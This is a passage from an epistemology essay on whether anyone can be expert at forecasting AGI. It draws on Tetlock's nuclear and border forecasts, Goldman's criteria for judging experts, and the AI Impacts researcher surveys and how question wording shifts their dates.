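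Tetlock had also asked a few longer-term questions that could not be scored until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same, and also judged whether 40 borders or states would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers counted forecasters as experts if they said they had worked or published on the subject.

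They scored the answers with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The 25-year forecasts scored as follows.

| | Nuclear weapons: experts | Nuclear weapons: others | Borders: experts | Borders: others |
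|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability where the change happened | 72% | 52% | 37% | 41% |
| Average probability where it did not | 9% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| Brier score | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The experts were clearly better on nuclear weapons, and they managed this without giving every country a high chance. Across all three periods, when they put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Expertise made no difference on borders, where both groups did slightly better than someone who knew in advance how often borders would change but not which ones.

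The nuclear result shows that some people can be expert about events decades away, but it rests on only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), two of which count twice because they were on both lists. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could not give a probability between 0% and 10%. The researchers also picked things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance of being right, whereas AI has been changing fast.

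Tetlock and colleagues do not establish why expertise helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons but not with those about borders. One possible reason is that a country has to build reactors and enrichment plants before it has a bomb, and specialists know which of these steps to watch, whereas borders often move because of a war or political collapse that few people saw coming. If so, forecasts of how much computing power AI companies will have may be more like the nuclear forecasts, because data centres take years to build and are hard to hide. Forecasts of how societies will respond to AI may be more like the border forecasts.

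The same forecasters also gave probabilities for the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which is closer to AGI in that it had not happened since 1945. In 1997 the experts on nuclear weapons put the chance within ten years at 5% and the others put it at 13%, so the experts scored better when it did not happen. But Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the experts a worse Brier score (0.85) than the others (0.73). A single rare event can therefore determine how good a forecaster appears to be. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same figure, 40% and 42%, so specialist knowledge did not lead to a distinctive view of the very long run.

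Some forecasting mistakes can be identified before the outcome is known. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised that figure too little for longer periods. If the yearly chance stays constant, 10% over five years becomes 41% over 25. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and only 20% by 2051 has to explain why its yearly chance would fall.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes much further, concluding from research on experts that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and so are not evidence at all. Mizrahi compares such experts to a watch that shows the right time 55% of the time, which nobody would trust, and cites experiments in which judges, doctors and philosophers showed the same biases as everyone else. But people can share a bias and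 still differ in accuracy, and both the weather forecasters and the experts on nuclear weapons did better than Mizrahi's claim allows. The watch is also a poor comparison, because an adviser who is right 55% of the time on yes-or-no questions should still move a listener's credence a little, as with the weak advisers in the previous section.

### How AI timelines compare

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, applied this research to predictions of human-level AI, using a list of task features drawn from Shanteau's work and from Kahneman and Klein's. Experts tend to do well when tasks repeat, feedback is available and they can break the problem into parts. They tend to do badly when each task is unique, they can rely only on subjective analysis and specialists disagree even about what they are looking at. The only feature that clearly favoured AI predictions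 was that people expect some of them to be wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala looked at 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, so many must have been badly wrong. The paper's best-known finding, which was mistaken, was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, with both groups tending to put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away.

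Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had apparently misread a column recording how each prediction was reached. Its "expert authority" category covered both experts who gave no further reasons and laypeople who cited experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. Sarma and colleagues still repeated the original finding in 2026.

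Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who made them. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers the figures were 27% and 23%, and for people who were neither researchers nor futurists they were 13% and 50%. The data were sparse, and these differences do not show that any group was more accurate. Self-selection could produce the same pattern.

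The correction does not undermine the argument from task features, which still gives reason to expect poor predictions from anyone. But that argument treats "AI predictions" as a single task, and some questions about AI resemble weather forecasting much more than others do.

### Five questions about AI

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 2014 that collecting probabilities from experts makes sense only if there are people whose knowledge allows them to make predictions. Extensive knowledge of a subject is often not enough. Morgan thought it reasonable to ask climate scientists for the average temperature 150 years from now, given a stated path of greenhouse warming. He thought it much less reasonable to ask economists for the price of natural gas in 25 years, because the price depends far more on what people and governments choose to do.

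Morgan's condition can hold for one question about AI and fail for another. The table applies the requirements for learning from experience to five such questions.

| Question | Do similar cases repeat? | How soon does the answer come? | Is there a public criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will computing power cost? | Yes, with each generation of chips | Within a year or two | Mostly, though some large contracts are private |
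| What will AI models score on tests next year? | Yes, across many models and tests | Within a year | Yes, but tests wear out |
| How quickly will the economy take up AI? | A few loosely similar cases, such as electricity and computers | Early signs in months, full effects over decades | Several, which can point in different directions |
| When will AGI arrive? | No | Once, possibly decades from now | Several competing definitions |
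| What will follow AGI? | No, unless earlier economic revolutions count | Only after AGI | None that everyone accepts |

Forecasting computing costs and test scores is the part of AI forecasting most like weather forecasting, because someone can make dozens of predictions, see the results and improve. Expertise is therefore possible, but whether anyone has it must be judged by the accuracy of their predictions. The tests also change. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, close to the human experts' 90%. Forecasters who had learned how MMLU scores rise then had to start again with harder tests.

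Forecasters of AI's economic uptake get plenty of feedback but cannot agree on what it means. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months, faster than almost any earlier software. But researchers who studied the Danish labour market up to early 2024 found hardly any effect. Sarma and colleagues point out that this fits both a slow technology and the early years of a transformative one, because electricity also took decades to raise measured productivity. An economist could follow AI adoption closely for ten years and still not know which explanation was right.

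The date of AGI fails on all three counts, and so does the question of what comes after it. People even define the speed of an AI "takeoff" differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, and calls a takeoff fast if that takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic output, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If AI improved very fast inside a laboratory but took years to reach the rest of the economy, someone who predicted a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense and someone who predicted a slow one in Christiano's could both claim to have been right.

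Nobody can therefore have learned to predict AGI through practice, which rules out the kind of expertise that the nurses had. But people can also predict something new from a well-tested theory. Climate scientists can say something about the temperature in 2150 because they understand the physics and have checked it against the past. The nearest thing AI has to such a theory is its *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's errors shrink as developers use more data and computing power. These laws have held up well, but they mostly describe errors in predicting text, and there is no accepted theory of how small those errors must be before a model can do a lawyer's job.

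Sarma and colleagues rate the available signals in roughly the same order. They call trends in computing power highly robust, the continuation of scaling laws moderately robust, and predictions of specific dates not very robust. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they have proved.

### Whether expertise in the parts adds up

Someone who thinks there can be experts on AGI might reply that nobody needs to be an expert on the whole question of when it will arrive, because the answer depends on smaller questions, several of which already have experts. Hardware specialists could forecast computing power, machine learning researchers could say what capabilities it will make possible, and economists could work out the rest.

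Experts in some fields can estimate a risk by combining what they know about several factors. Tetlock and colleagues mention structural engineers, who cannot say exactly when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk depends on the slope, the soil, the depth of the foundations and the severity of storms. Engineers can combine these factors because many houses have been built on hills and some have fallen, which provides evidence about the factors' combined effect as well as about each one.

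Without such evidence, forecasters who know part of a question well can still give a bad answer to the whole. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 estimating the chance that North Korea would survive another ten years and get nuclear weapons. The first thinks it has a 20% chance of surviving, and a 90% chance of getting the weapons if it does. The second thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving, and a 20% chance of getting the weapons if it does. Both would answer 18%. If each is right about the part they rated 90% likely, the correct figure is 81%. Averaging their final answers would still give 18%, and only someone able to judge which forecaster to trust on which part could do better.

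Small errors also compound. If AGI by some date requires five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is 33%. If each has a 90% chance, the overall chance is 59%. Experts who differ by at most ten percentage points on each step could therefore disagree about whether AGI by that date is more likely than not.

Several of the judgements that connect the parts belong to no field. One is how test scores translate into useful work. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, but the trial shows that someone who had predicted every test score correctly could still have been wrong about the effect on programmers.

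Another question is whether progress to AGI needs only more of what companies are already doing, or also new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala call this the difference between grind and insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind, such as when a large team will finish a video game. Predicting insight is much harder. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for about 150 years by 2012, and nobody could say when it would be solved. If AI systems can supply insights too, new ideas may come to depend partly on how much computing power people use to look for them, which would make them easier to forecast. But knowing whether that holds for the ideas AGI requires would take expertise that neither chip specialists nor mathematicians have.

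The parts also affect each other. Faster uptake brings AI companies more revenue, which pays for more computing power, and better AI may speed up the research that produces the next model. A hardware specialist who assumes normal growth in demand and an economist who takes the hardware forecast as given could both do good work and still leave out the feedback loop that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about. Forecasters also have to judge which earlier technologies AI resembles. The economist knows how electricity spread, but not whether machines that can help with their own installation will spread the same way.

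Fileva describes a similar gap in the advice to lock down during the Covid pandemic. Epidemiologists were experts on how the virus spread, but whether a lockdown was a good idea also depended on its effects on the economy and on people living alone, and on how much each of these mattered. Even unanimous agreement among epidemiologists would not have been expert opinion on the whole question. The same is true of agreement among AI researchers on a date for AGI, if that date rests on assumptions about investment or regulation.

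People could still get better at making some of these connections. Each new model gives forecasters a chance to predict how a rise in test scores will change the time programmers need for real tasks, or how much faster a laboratory's research will go. These questions recur every few months, and enough trials like METR's would provide public answers. Someone who predicted those answers well for several years would know more than a careful outsider about how AI abilities turn into results. Their forecast of AGI would therefore deserve extra weight, though it would still assume that what they had learned from weaker systems held for much stronger ones.

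## How an outsider can tell who is an expert

A forecaster who had earned extra weight in this way would be no help to outsiders if they could not tell the forecaster apart from everyone else who sounds confident. Goldman describes this problem as a choice between two people who claim to be experts but contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject that they would trust, so they cannot side with whoever agrees with them.

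Jurors face a similar choice when two eyewitnesses describe the same crime differently. They did not see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was really there and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman looks for equivalent checks on people whose expertise is intellectual, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each side gives, including its answers to the other side
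- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people able to judge expertise, including degrees and professional posts
- interests and biases that might distort what someone says
- track records of past answers

Agreement and appraisals help only a novice who can already identify some experts. But anyone can look at arguments, interests and track records, even in a subject that no university teaches. If these provide any evidence of expertise, a reason to defer need not come from a recognised profession, and the argument that deferring is impossible loses one of its premises. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. However, Huang found in *Track Records*, using a computer model of a scientific community, that even fully public track records can fail to identify the real experts.

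### Two forecasts eighteen years apart

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Ege Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the two men as examples of very short and long timelines in his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*.

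A newcomer who knows nothing about AI can see that Amodei's forecast is about what machines will be able to do, while Erdil's is about who will be doing the work. A company could build Amodei's country of geniuses in 2027 and still need years to get enough chips, win over customers and satisfy regulators. It is hard to see those delays lasting 18 years, though, because the geniuses would presumably be good at shortening them.

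The two men also express their uncertainty differently. Amodei's first statement gave the most likely dates, while Erdil gave the date by which he thinks the chance reaches 50%. Even one person's most likely date can differ from their 50% date. When Ord wrote the essay in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then, and his 50% date was 2030. Amodei's "almost certainly" by 2030 is harder to reconcile with Erdil's view, which leaves an even chance that people will still be doing some remote work after 2045.

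Erdil has since moved closer to Amodei. By November 2026 his median estimate for full automation was 2040, and his estimates for automating remote jobs had been getting earlier since 2023. Amodei's forecast window runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call him wrong.

### What an outsider can check

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a novice cannot know whether it is true, and *exoteric* if they can. Some statements are esoteric because the novice does not understand the words. In the AI debate, the novice usually understands the words but cannot check the claim. For example, most people roughly understand what Amodei means by "a country of geniuses", but they cannot tell whether one is two years away.

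The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 most people could only have guessed whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer, without learning any astronomy, that this person has special knowledge. Luck is an especially poor explanation when a question has many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses one medicine from tens of thousands.

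Amodei's forecast will be harder to check than a forecast of an eclipse, even once its date arrives. In the Forethought essay, Ord compares people approaching AGI to hikers climbing into a cloud. The haze thickens so gradually that the hikers cannot say when they entered the cloud, although they will all agree later that they are above it. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best AI systems already counted as AGI. Ord would set a higher standard but accepts that the question is debatable. If Amodei announces at the end of 2027 that his forecast was right, novices may need an expert to judge whether it was.

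Erdil's target is easier to check, because anyone can find out whether companies still pay people to work remotely. But his median date for full automation was 2045, so by his own estimate there was an even chance of having to wait beyond then to see it.

Outsiders can check some forecasts much sooner. Amodei also said that building such an AI would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Within a few years, they can use company accounts and news reports to check whether AI developers are spending on that scale. If developers are, that is evidence that Amodei understands what AI costs to build, but much weaker evidence that he knows what it will be able to do.

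### Unanswered objections

A novice can rarely follow an expert's argument well enough to be convinced by it. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that laypeople's trust in experts must be blind, because they do not have the experts' reasons. Goldman replies that a novice can still have reasons to think one expert's case is better than another's.

Suppose one expert has an objection to every piece of evidence a second expert offers, but the second never manages to object to the first's evidence. A novice cannot judge whether the objections are sound, but a plausible explanation is that the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. The step from knowing more to being right is weak for predictions of when AGI will arrive, because a person can know the evidence thoroughly and still predict badly.

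Goldman also gives a little weight to quick, smooth answers, since they suggest that someone has already thought about the other side's points. But skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression without the knowledge, and chief executives who regularly present to investors get a lot of practice at sounding sure. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also good at debating.

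This test does not separate Amodei from Erdil very well. Amodei's two statements give dates without reasons, so a newcomer would have to look for the reasons in his longer writings. Erdil has argued in public with Kokotajlo, whose dates are much closer to Amodei's, and each has a reply to the other. Erdil replies that the evidence is too thin to justify Kokotajlo's confidence. That reply would fit almost any forecast of a new technology, so a newcomer should not give Erdil much credit just for having an answer. If one of them kept avoiding the same objection, that would be stronger evidence, but a newcomer would have to follow the debate for some time to notice.

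### Credentials

Institutions give degrees and posts to people who have mastered the methods and facts those institutions consider fundamental, so a credential is only as good as the judgement of whoever awarded it. Goldman thinks novices can sometimes trace that judgement back to results they can check. If people who have shown their expertise through results train others, the trainees are probably experts too. Patients who trust a young surgeon rely on a chain of training that goes back to surgeons whose patients visibly recovered. AGI forecasting has no such chain, because nobody has yet shown by results that they can do it.

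A newcomer can learn within minutes that Amodei runs a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, and that Erdil co-founded Epoch AI and now works at Google DeepMind. Their backgrounds are good evidence that both know the subject, but not that either can forecast how AI will develop.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson suggests ranking experts, with people who hold undergraduate degrees near the bottom, then those with doctorates, then active researchers, and winners of major grants and awards at the top. In machine learning, someone who expects AGI soon could cite Hassabis and a sceptic could cite LeCun, both of whom rank near the top. Levy observes that lasting disputes usually have people with excellent credentials on both sides. Even the campaign to cast doubt on climate change had the support of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

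### Interests

Novices can often find out about an expert's financial interests more easily than about anything else that matters. If a novice knows only that one of two experts has a reason to mislead people and the other does not, Goldman thinks the novice should trust the other one more. The biased expert may still be sincere. For example, a witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire has a reputation among those lawyers to protect, and may come to see cases their way.

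Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. The reports reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when non-profit organisations had paid for the research, but only 5% of the time when drug companies had. Suppose that both groups studied equally good drugs and that the non-profit reports were always right. Out of 100 drugs, 38 would then deserve an unfavourable report, but only 5 would get one from the companies. Even if those 5 all deserved it, so did 33 of the other 95. Learning that a company's report was not unfavourable should therefore raise someone's confidence in the drug only from 62% to about 65%. This calculation probably overstates the bias, because companies may pay for research mainly on their most promising drugs.

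Amodei has an obvious interest in predicting an early date. He forecasts that the technology will cost tens of billions of dollars or more, and people are more willing to invest that much if they expect results soon. This is a reason to give the 2027 date less weight, but not to think it false. Erdil's pay also comes from a company that sells AI. But Hassabis, who runs it, expects AGI much sooner than Erdil does, so Erdil's job probably does not explain his later date. Erdil's move from 2045 to 2040 is as hard to interpret as Hassabis's changes of mind. Erdil may have had a slightly different kind of automation in mind.

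A bias that everyone in a field shares is much harder for a novice to notice. Goldman warns that researchers may exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders in order to attract funding. Organisations that forecast AI would find it harder to raise money if most people thought AGI was a century away. Amodei and Erdil could therefore both be biased towards early dates, and comparing their forecasts would not reveal it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has pointed out that before ChatGPT, people who talked about short timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years. Even Erdil's forecast is fairly short by that standard.

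### Subjects where only experts can recognise experts

In some subjects, people may need to be experts already to tell who else is. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls such a subject a *cognitive island*. This happens when outsiders have no test of expertise that they can understand, and the subject has no links to another subject that has such a test.

Most practical subjects fail the first condition, since anyone can see whether a mechanic has fixed their car. Particle physics meets the first condition but fails the second. Most people cannot tell good particle physics from bad, but nuclear engineers depend on the field, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands, because a person with bad moral judgement will not recognise good moral advice, and no practical subject depends on moral experts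 being right.

Even in a field where it takes expertise to recognise experts, people who already have some ability can find better judges than themselves. Nguyen gives the example of an academic adviser whose objections keep changing a student's mind, which gives the student reason to think the adviser knows more. But the student has to judge for themselves whether the objections are good. Someone whose judgement is badly wrong will pick bad advisers, who will make that judgement worse. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*, and it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

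This can happen to two careful newcomers who start out 90% and 10% confident that AGI will arrive within ten years. They hear two advisers, one who says it will and one who says it won't. Both newcomers think each adviser is equally likely to be reliable (right 80% of the time) or guessing. The two answers cancel out, so neither newcomer should change their mind about AGI, but both should change their minds about the advisers. The newcomer at 90% should now be about 58% sure that the adviser who said yes is reliable and 32% sure about the one who said no. For the newcomer at 10%, these two figures should be reversed.

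Suppose the advisers disagree in the same way about an unrelated question, on which both newcomers start at 50%. The first newcomer should move to about 58% and the second to about 42%. They now disagree about this question only because they disagreed about AGI. This is a good way for the first newcomer to choose advisers if their 90% was well founded, but otherwise it spreads their mistake about AGI to the unrelated question.

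An outsider who can't tell who is an expert may not get closer to the truth by listening to everyone equally. Nguyen reports that the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner tested a policy of this kind in computer models, and that it led people towards the truth only if more confident people were also more likely to be right. Nobody has shown that more confident AI forecasters are more likely to be right.

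Some parts of AI forecasting are clearly not islands, because anyone can look up what chips cost or how a new model scored. The economic effects of AI are closer to what Nguyen calls a *cognitive swamp*, where tests exist but outsiders find them very hard to read. His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash. The date of AGI is more isolated still. It is linked to subjects that outsiders can check, but those links don't help them judge AGI forecasters. A working reactor is evidence for particle physics because engineers rely on the physics to build it. AGI forecasters rely on chip forecasts, so an accurate chip forecast is evidence about the people who made it, not about what AGI forecasters add. The closest thing to a reactor would be an investment that paid off only if someone's AGI date was right, but most investments in AI can pay off without AGI.

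The date of AGI is therefore like an island unless and until AGI arrives. Until then, a government could not settle the question by appointing a panel of the best forecasters, because people who disagree about AGI would also disagree about who belongs on the panel.

### Whether applying the tests takes expertise

Levy argues that Goldman's criteria cannot show an outsider who is an expert, even away from the islands. Levy accepts that people use the criteria and that they filter out some unreliable advice, but argues that people mostly use them to extend trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts a university will trust the professors it employs. If they trust the wrong institutions, they will end up trusting the wrong people, however carefully they check credentials and funding. To find out whether their initial trust was justified, they would have to apply the criteria much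 more deeply, which Levy thinks only an expert could do.

An outsider can see that experts have financial interests, but it is harder to tell how much those interests distort their work. The tobacco industry paid for a lot of research, some of it into real but rare causes of lung cancer, and it takes expertise to see why that money distorted the science in a way that public grants did not. Climate scientists also need grants, as people who doubt climate change often point out. Similarly, a newcomer can see that Anthropic needs investors and that forecasting organisations need donors, but would have to know a great deal about how these organisations work to say which need distorts forecasts more.

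Levy also doubts that track records help, arguing that if they showed clearly who was right, people would already have used them to settle the dispute. This argument is strong for climate change, where people still disagree about decades of records. It is weaker for forecasts, which people may still dispute only because the date has not arrived. No one could check Amodei's forecast in 2025, but if the result is clear at the end of 2027, a newcomer will be able to check it without having to rely on anyone's university affiliation.

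Levy concedes in a footnote that judging between two answers may take less expertise than working one out, because the judge can start from whatever the two sides agree on. Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example, agree that a lot depends on whether AI can rapidly improve itself. A newcomer could learn more from a month spent on that question than from a month of reading about AI in general.

The best reply, however, is that people can defer without settling the dispute. To defer partially, they need only some evidence that is more likely if a forecaster is reliable than if they are not. A newcomer can give Amodei's date a bit less weight because of his financial interest without deciding that Erdil is right. Levy's objection does count against a newcomer who uses the criteria to decide which forecaster is right.

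### Trespassing where there is no field

Levy compares novices who choose between experts to experts who judge matters outside their own field. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls people trespassers when they are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. The chemist Linus Pauling, for example, won two Nobel Prizes and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested such treatments and found they did not work as claimed, he accused them of fraud.

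Experts can trespass when they forecast AGI, even though no discipline owns the subject, because Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be very narrow and need not match a university department. Many questions also belong to several fields at once. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all have evidence about what killed the dinosaurs, and none of them can answer responsibly from their own evidence alone. When AGI will arrive is the same kind of question. Amodei expected his "country of geniuses" to have profound effects on the economy and on security, and knowing how to train an AI model does not make someone a good judge of either.

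Trespassers can argue that their skills carry over to the new field, as superforecasters could about AGI. Ballantyne is doubtful, because psychologists have found that skills often do not transfer to new settings. Children in Brazil who could do sums accurately while selling food in the street failed at similar sums on paper in school. In a 1941 experiment, boys shooting at an underwater target adapted faster to a change in its depth if they had learned how water bends light. Their knowledge carried over because the new task worked in the same way as the old one. Nobody yet knows whether forecasting AGI works in the same way as forecasting elections.

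Researchers can also contribute without trespassing on another field. An economist can say what would happen to wages if machines could do all office work by 2035, without saying whether they will. Researchers can check their answers with a colleague from the other field, which Ballantyne compares to having a right of way across someone's land.

However, some of the judgements that an AGI forecast requires belong to no existing field. Levy distrusts trespassers because they are usually less reliable than the experts whose field they have entered. That reason doesn't apply where there are no such experts, so Amodei and Erdil have little right to tell anyone else to keep out. But Ballantyne argues that trespassers should be less confident because they lack evidence and skills that the question requires, and on these judgements everyone lacks them. So although anyone may investigate when AGI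 will arrive, they should not be sure of their answer.

Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that even a trespasser with the right skills and evidence needs a good sense of how and to whom to defer. A programmer who estimates an AGI date from test scores may be as well placed as anyone to do so, but should still listen to economists about how long companies take to adopt new tools.

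## What surveys of experts measure and what their agreement is worth

An outsider who cannot tell which forecaster to trust could instead survey hundreds of them and use the average. Goldman's list of evidence includes agreement among experts, which a survey seems to provide. But the organisers still have to decide whom to ask and how to word the questions, and on advanced AI these decisions can change the answer by decades. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the people who agree rely on the same information.

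### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the best-known survey on the subject in October 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, whose journal version appeared in October 2025. They wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. To their knowledge, no earlier survey had included as many AI researchers.

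For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. For HLMI, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In the 2022 survey, it reached 50% in 2060. This 13-year shift was sudden, since the date had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

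AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). AI Impacts does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. The newest published answers are therefore three years old. Tom Adamczewski has since reanalysed those answers and, according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, released code that lets anyone do the same.

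### How the wording moves the date

Grace and colleagues asked another randomly chosen group of respondents about *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them, and to ignore advantages that come from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. The average estimated chance of full automation reached 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116.

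The two questions describe nearly the same event. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should give full automation about the same chance by then. Instead, the 50% date for full automation was 69 years later, and the gap was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. Respondents got one question or the other at random, so it is very unlikely that the gap arose because the second group happened to contain more sceptics.

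Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and full automation dates. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a hard case may have led them to give a later date for full automation. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also think that a job is more than its tasks, since somebody has to decide what needs doing next.

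A smaller change in wording also mattered. Half the respondents estimated when the chance of reaching a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years (by about 2040), and the second within 34 (by about 2057). The published figure of 2047 combines the two. Such effects can be far larger when people estimate small risks. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

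Wording also complicates the survey's findings on the dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Grace and colleagues described an argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Respondents who instead estimated the chance of a dramatic speed-up after HLMI gave a median of 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years. These answers do not strictly contradict each other, because the periods differ and an argument can be "broadly correct" even if its numbers are off. But quoting only "about even" would make researchers sound much closer to Kokotajlo than quoting only "20%".

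The gaps suggest that most respondents had no settled forecast and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. So the surveys measure how people who understand the technology answer questions about its future, often with little preparation. Their answers are still evidence, but weaker evidence than considered forecasts.

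For someone deciding how far to defer, the most useful results are those that hold under every wording of the question. Even with the wording that produced the latest dates, respondents as a group gave a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. The forecast dates for HLMI and full automation also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, by 13 and 48 years respectively. An outsider can reasonably conclude that in 2023 AI researchers as a group did not regard either as a remote possibility and expected both sooner than they had a year before. The survey does not justify quoting 2047 as the date experts expect.

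### Who answers

Critics of the survey have objected to its 15% response rate, which in principle leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose that half of those who answered thought HLMI more likely than not by 2047. The true share among all the researchers surveyed would be 7.5% if none of those who didn't answer agreed, and 92.5% if they all did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the answers alone cannot rule them out.

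Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but suggested that about 10% should be expected when a survey is sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar recent survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. This shows that the survey is no worse than similar ones, which may have the same problem. Whether the people who answered differ from those who did not matters more than the response rate.

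Grace has better evidence on that question. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people worried about AI had no obvious reason to be keener to reply. Grace's team offered payment to attract people with no special interest. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few left when they saw what the later questions were about. The team showed most questions to only a random part of the sample, which some critics mistook for many respondents skipping questions. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

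The team also looked up details of many people who had not replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who took their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI sooner. Correcting for their lower participation would make the average date slightly earlier, so a fuller sample would not necessarily have been more sceptical.

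Grace's strongest reply concerns risk rather than dates. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample, so committed worriers did not produce that figure. However, if most respondents had not thought much about the subject, their answers deserve less weight. Karnofsky's complaint that building a technology is different from forecasting it also applies more strongly if the sample resembles ordinary AI researchers.

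Some critics suspect that the survey was designed to please its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace answers that money for such work has been easy to find, and that the team raised a lot of it to pay respondents, which reduces bias. This makes deliberate distortion unlikely, but people who fund and run surveys about advanced AI may still tend to find the same questions worth asking.

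### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute built the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which runs monthly, partly to avoid the weaknesses of one-off surveys. Panellists answer repeatedly and have more reason to think hard, since the Institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and adds prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey.

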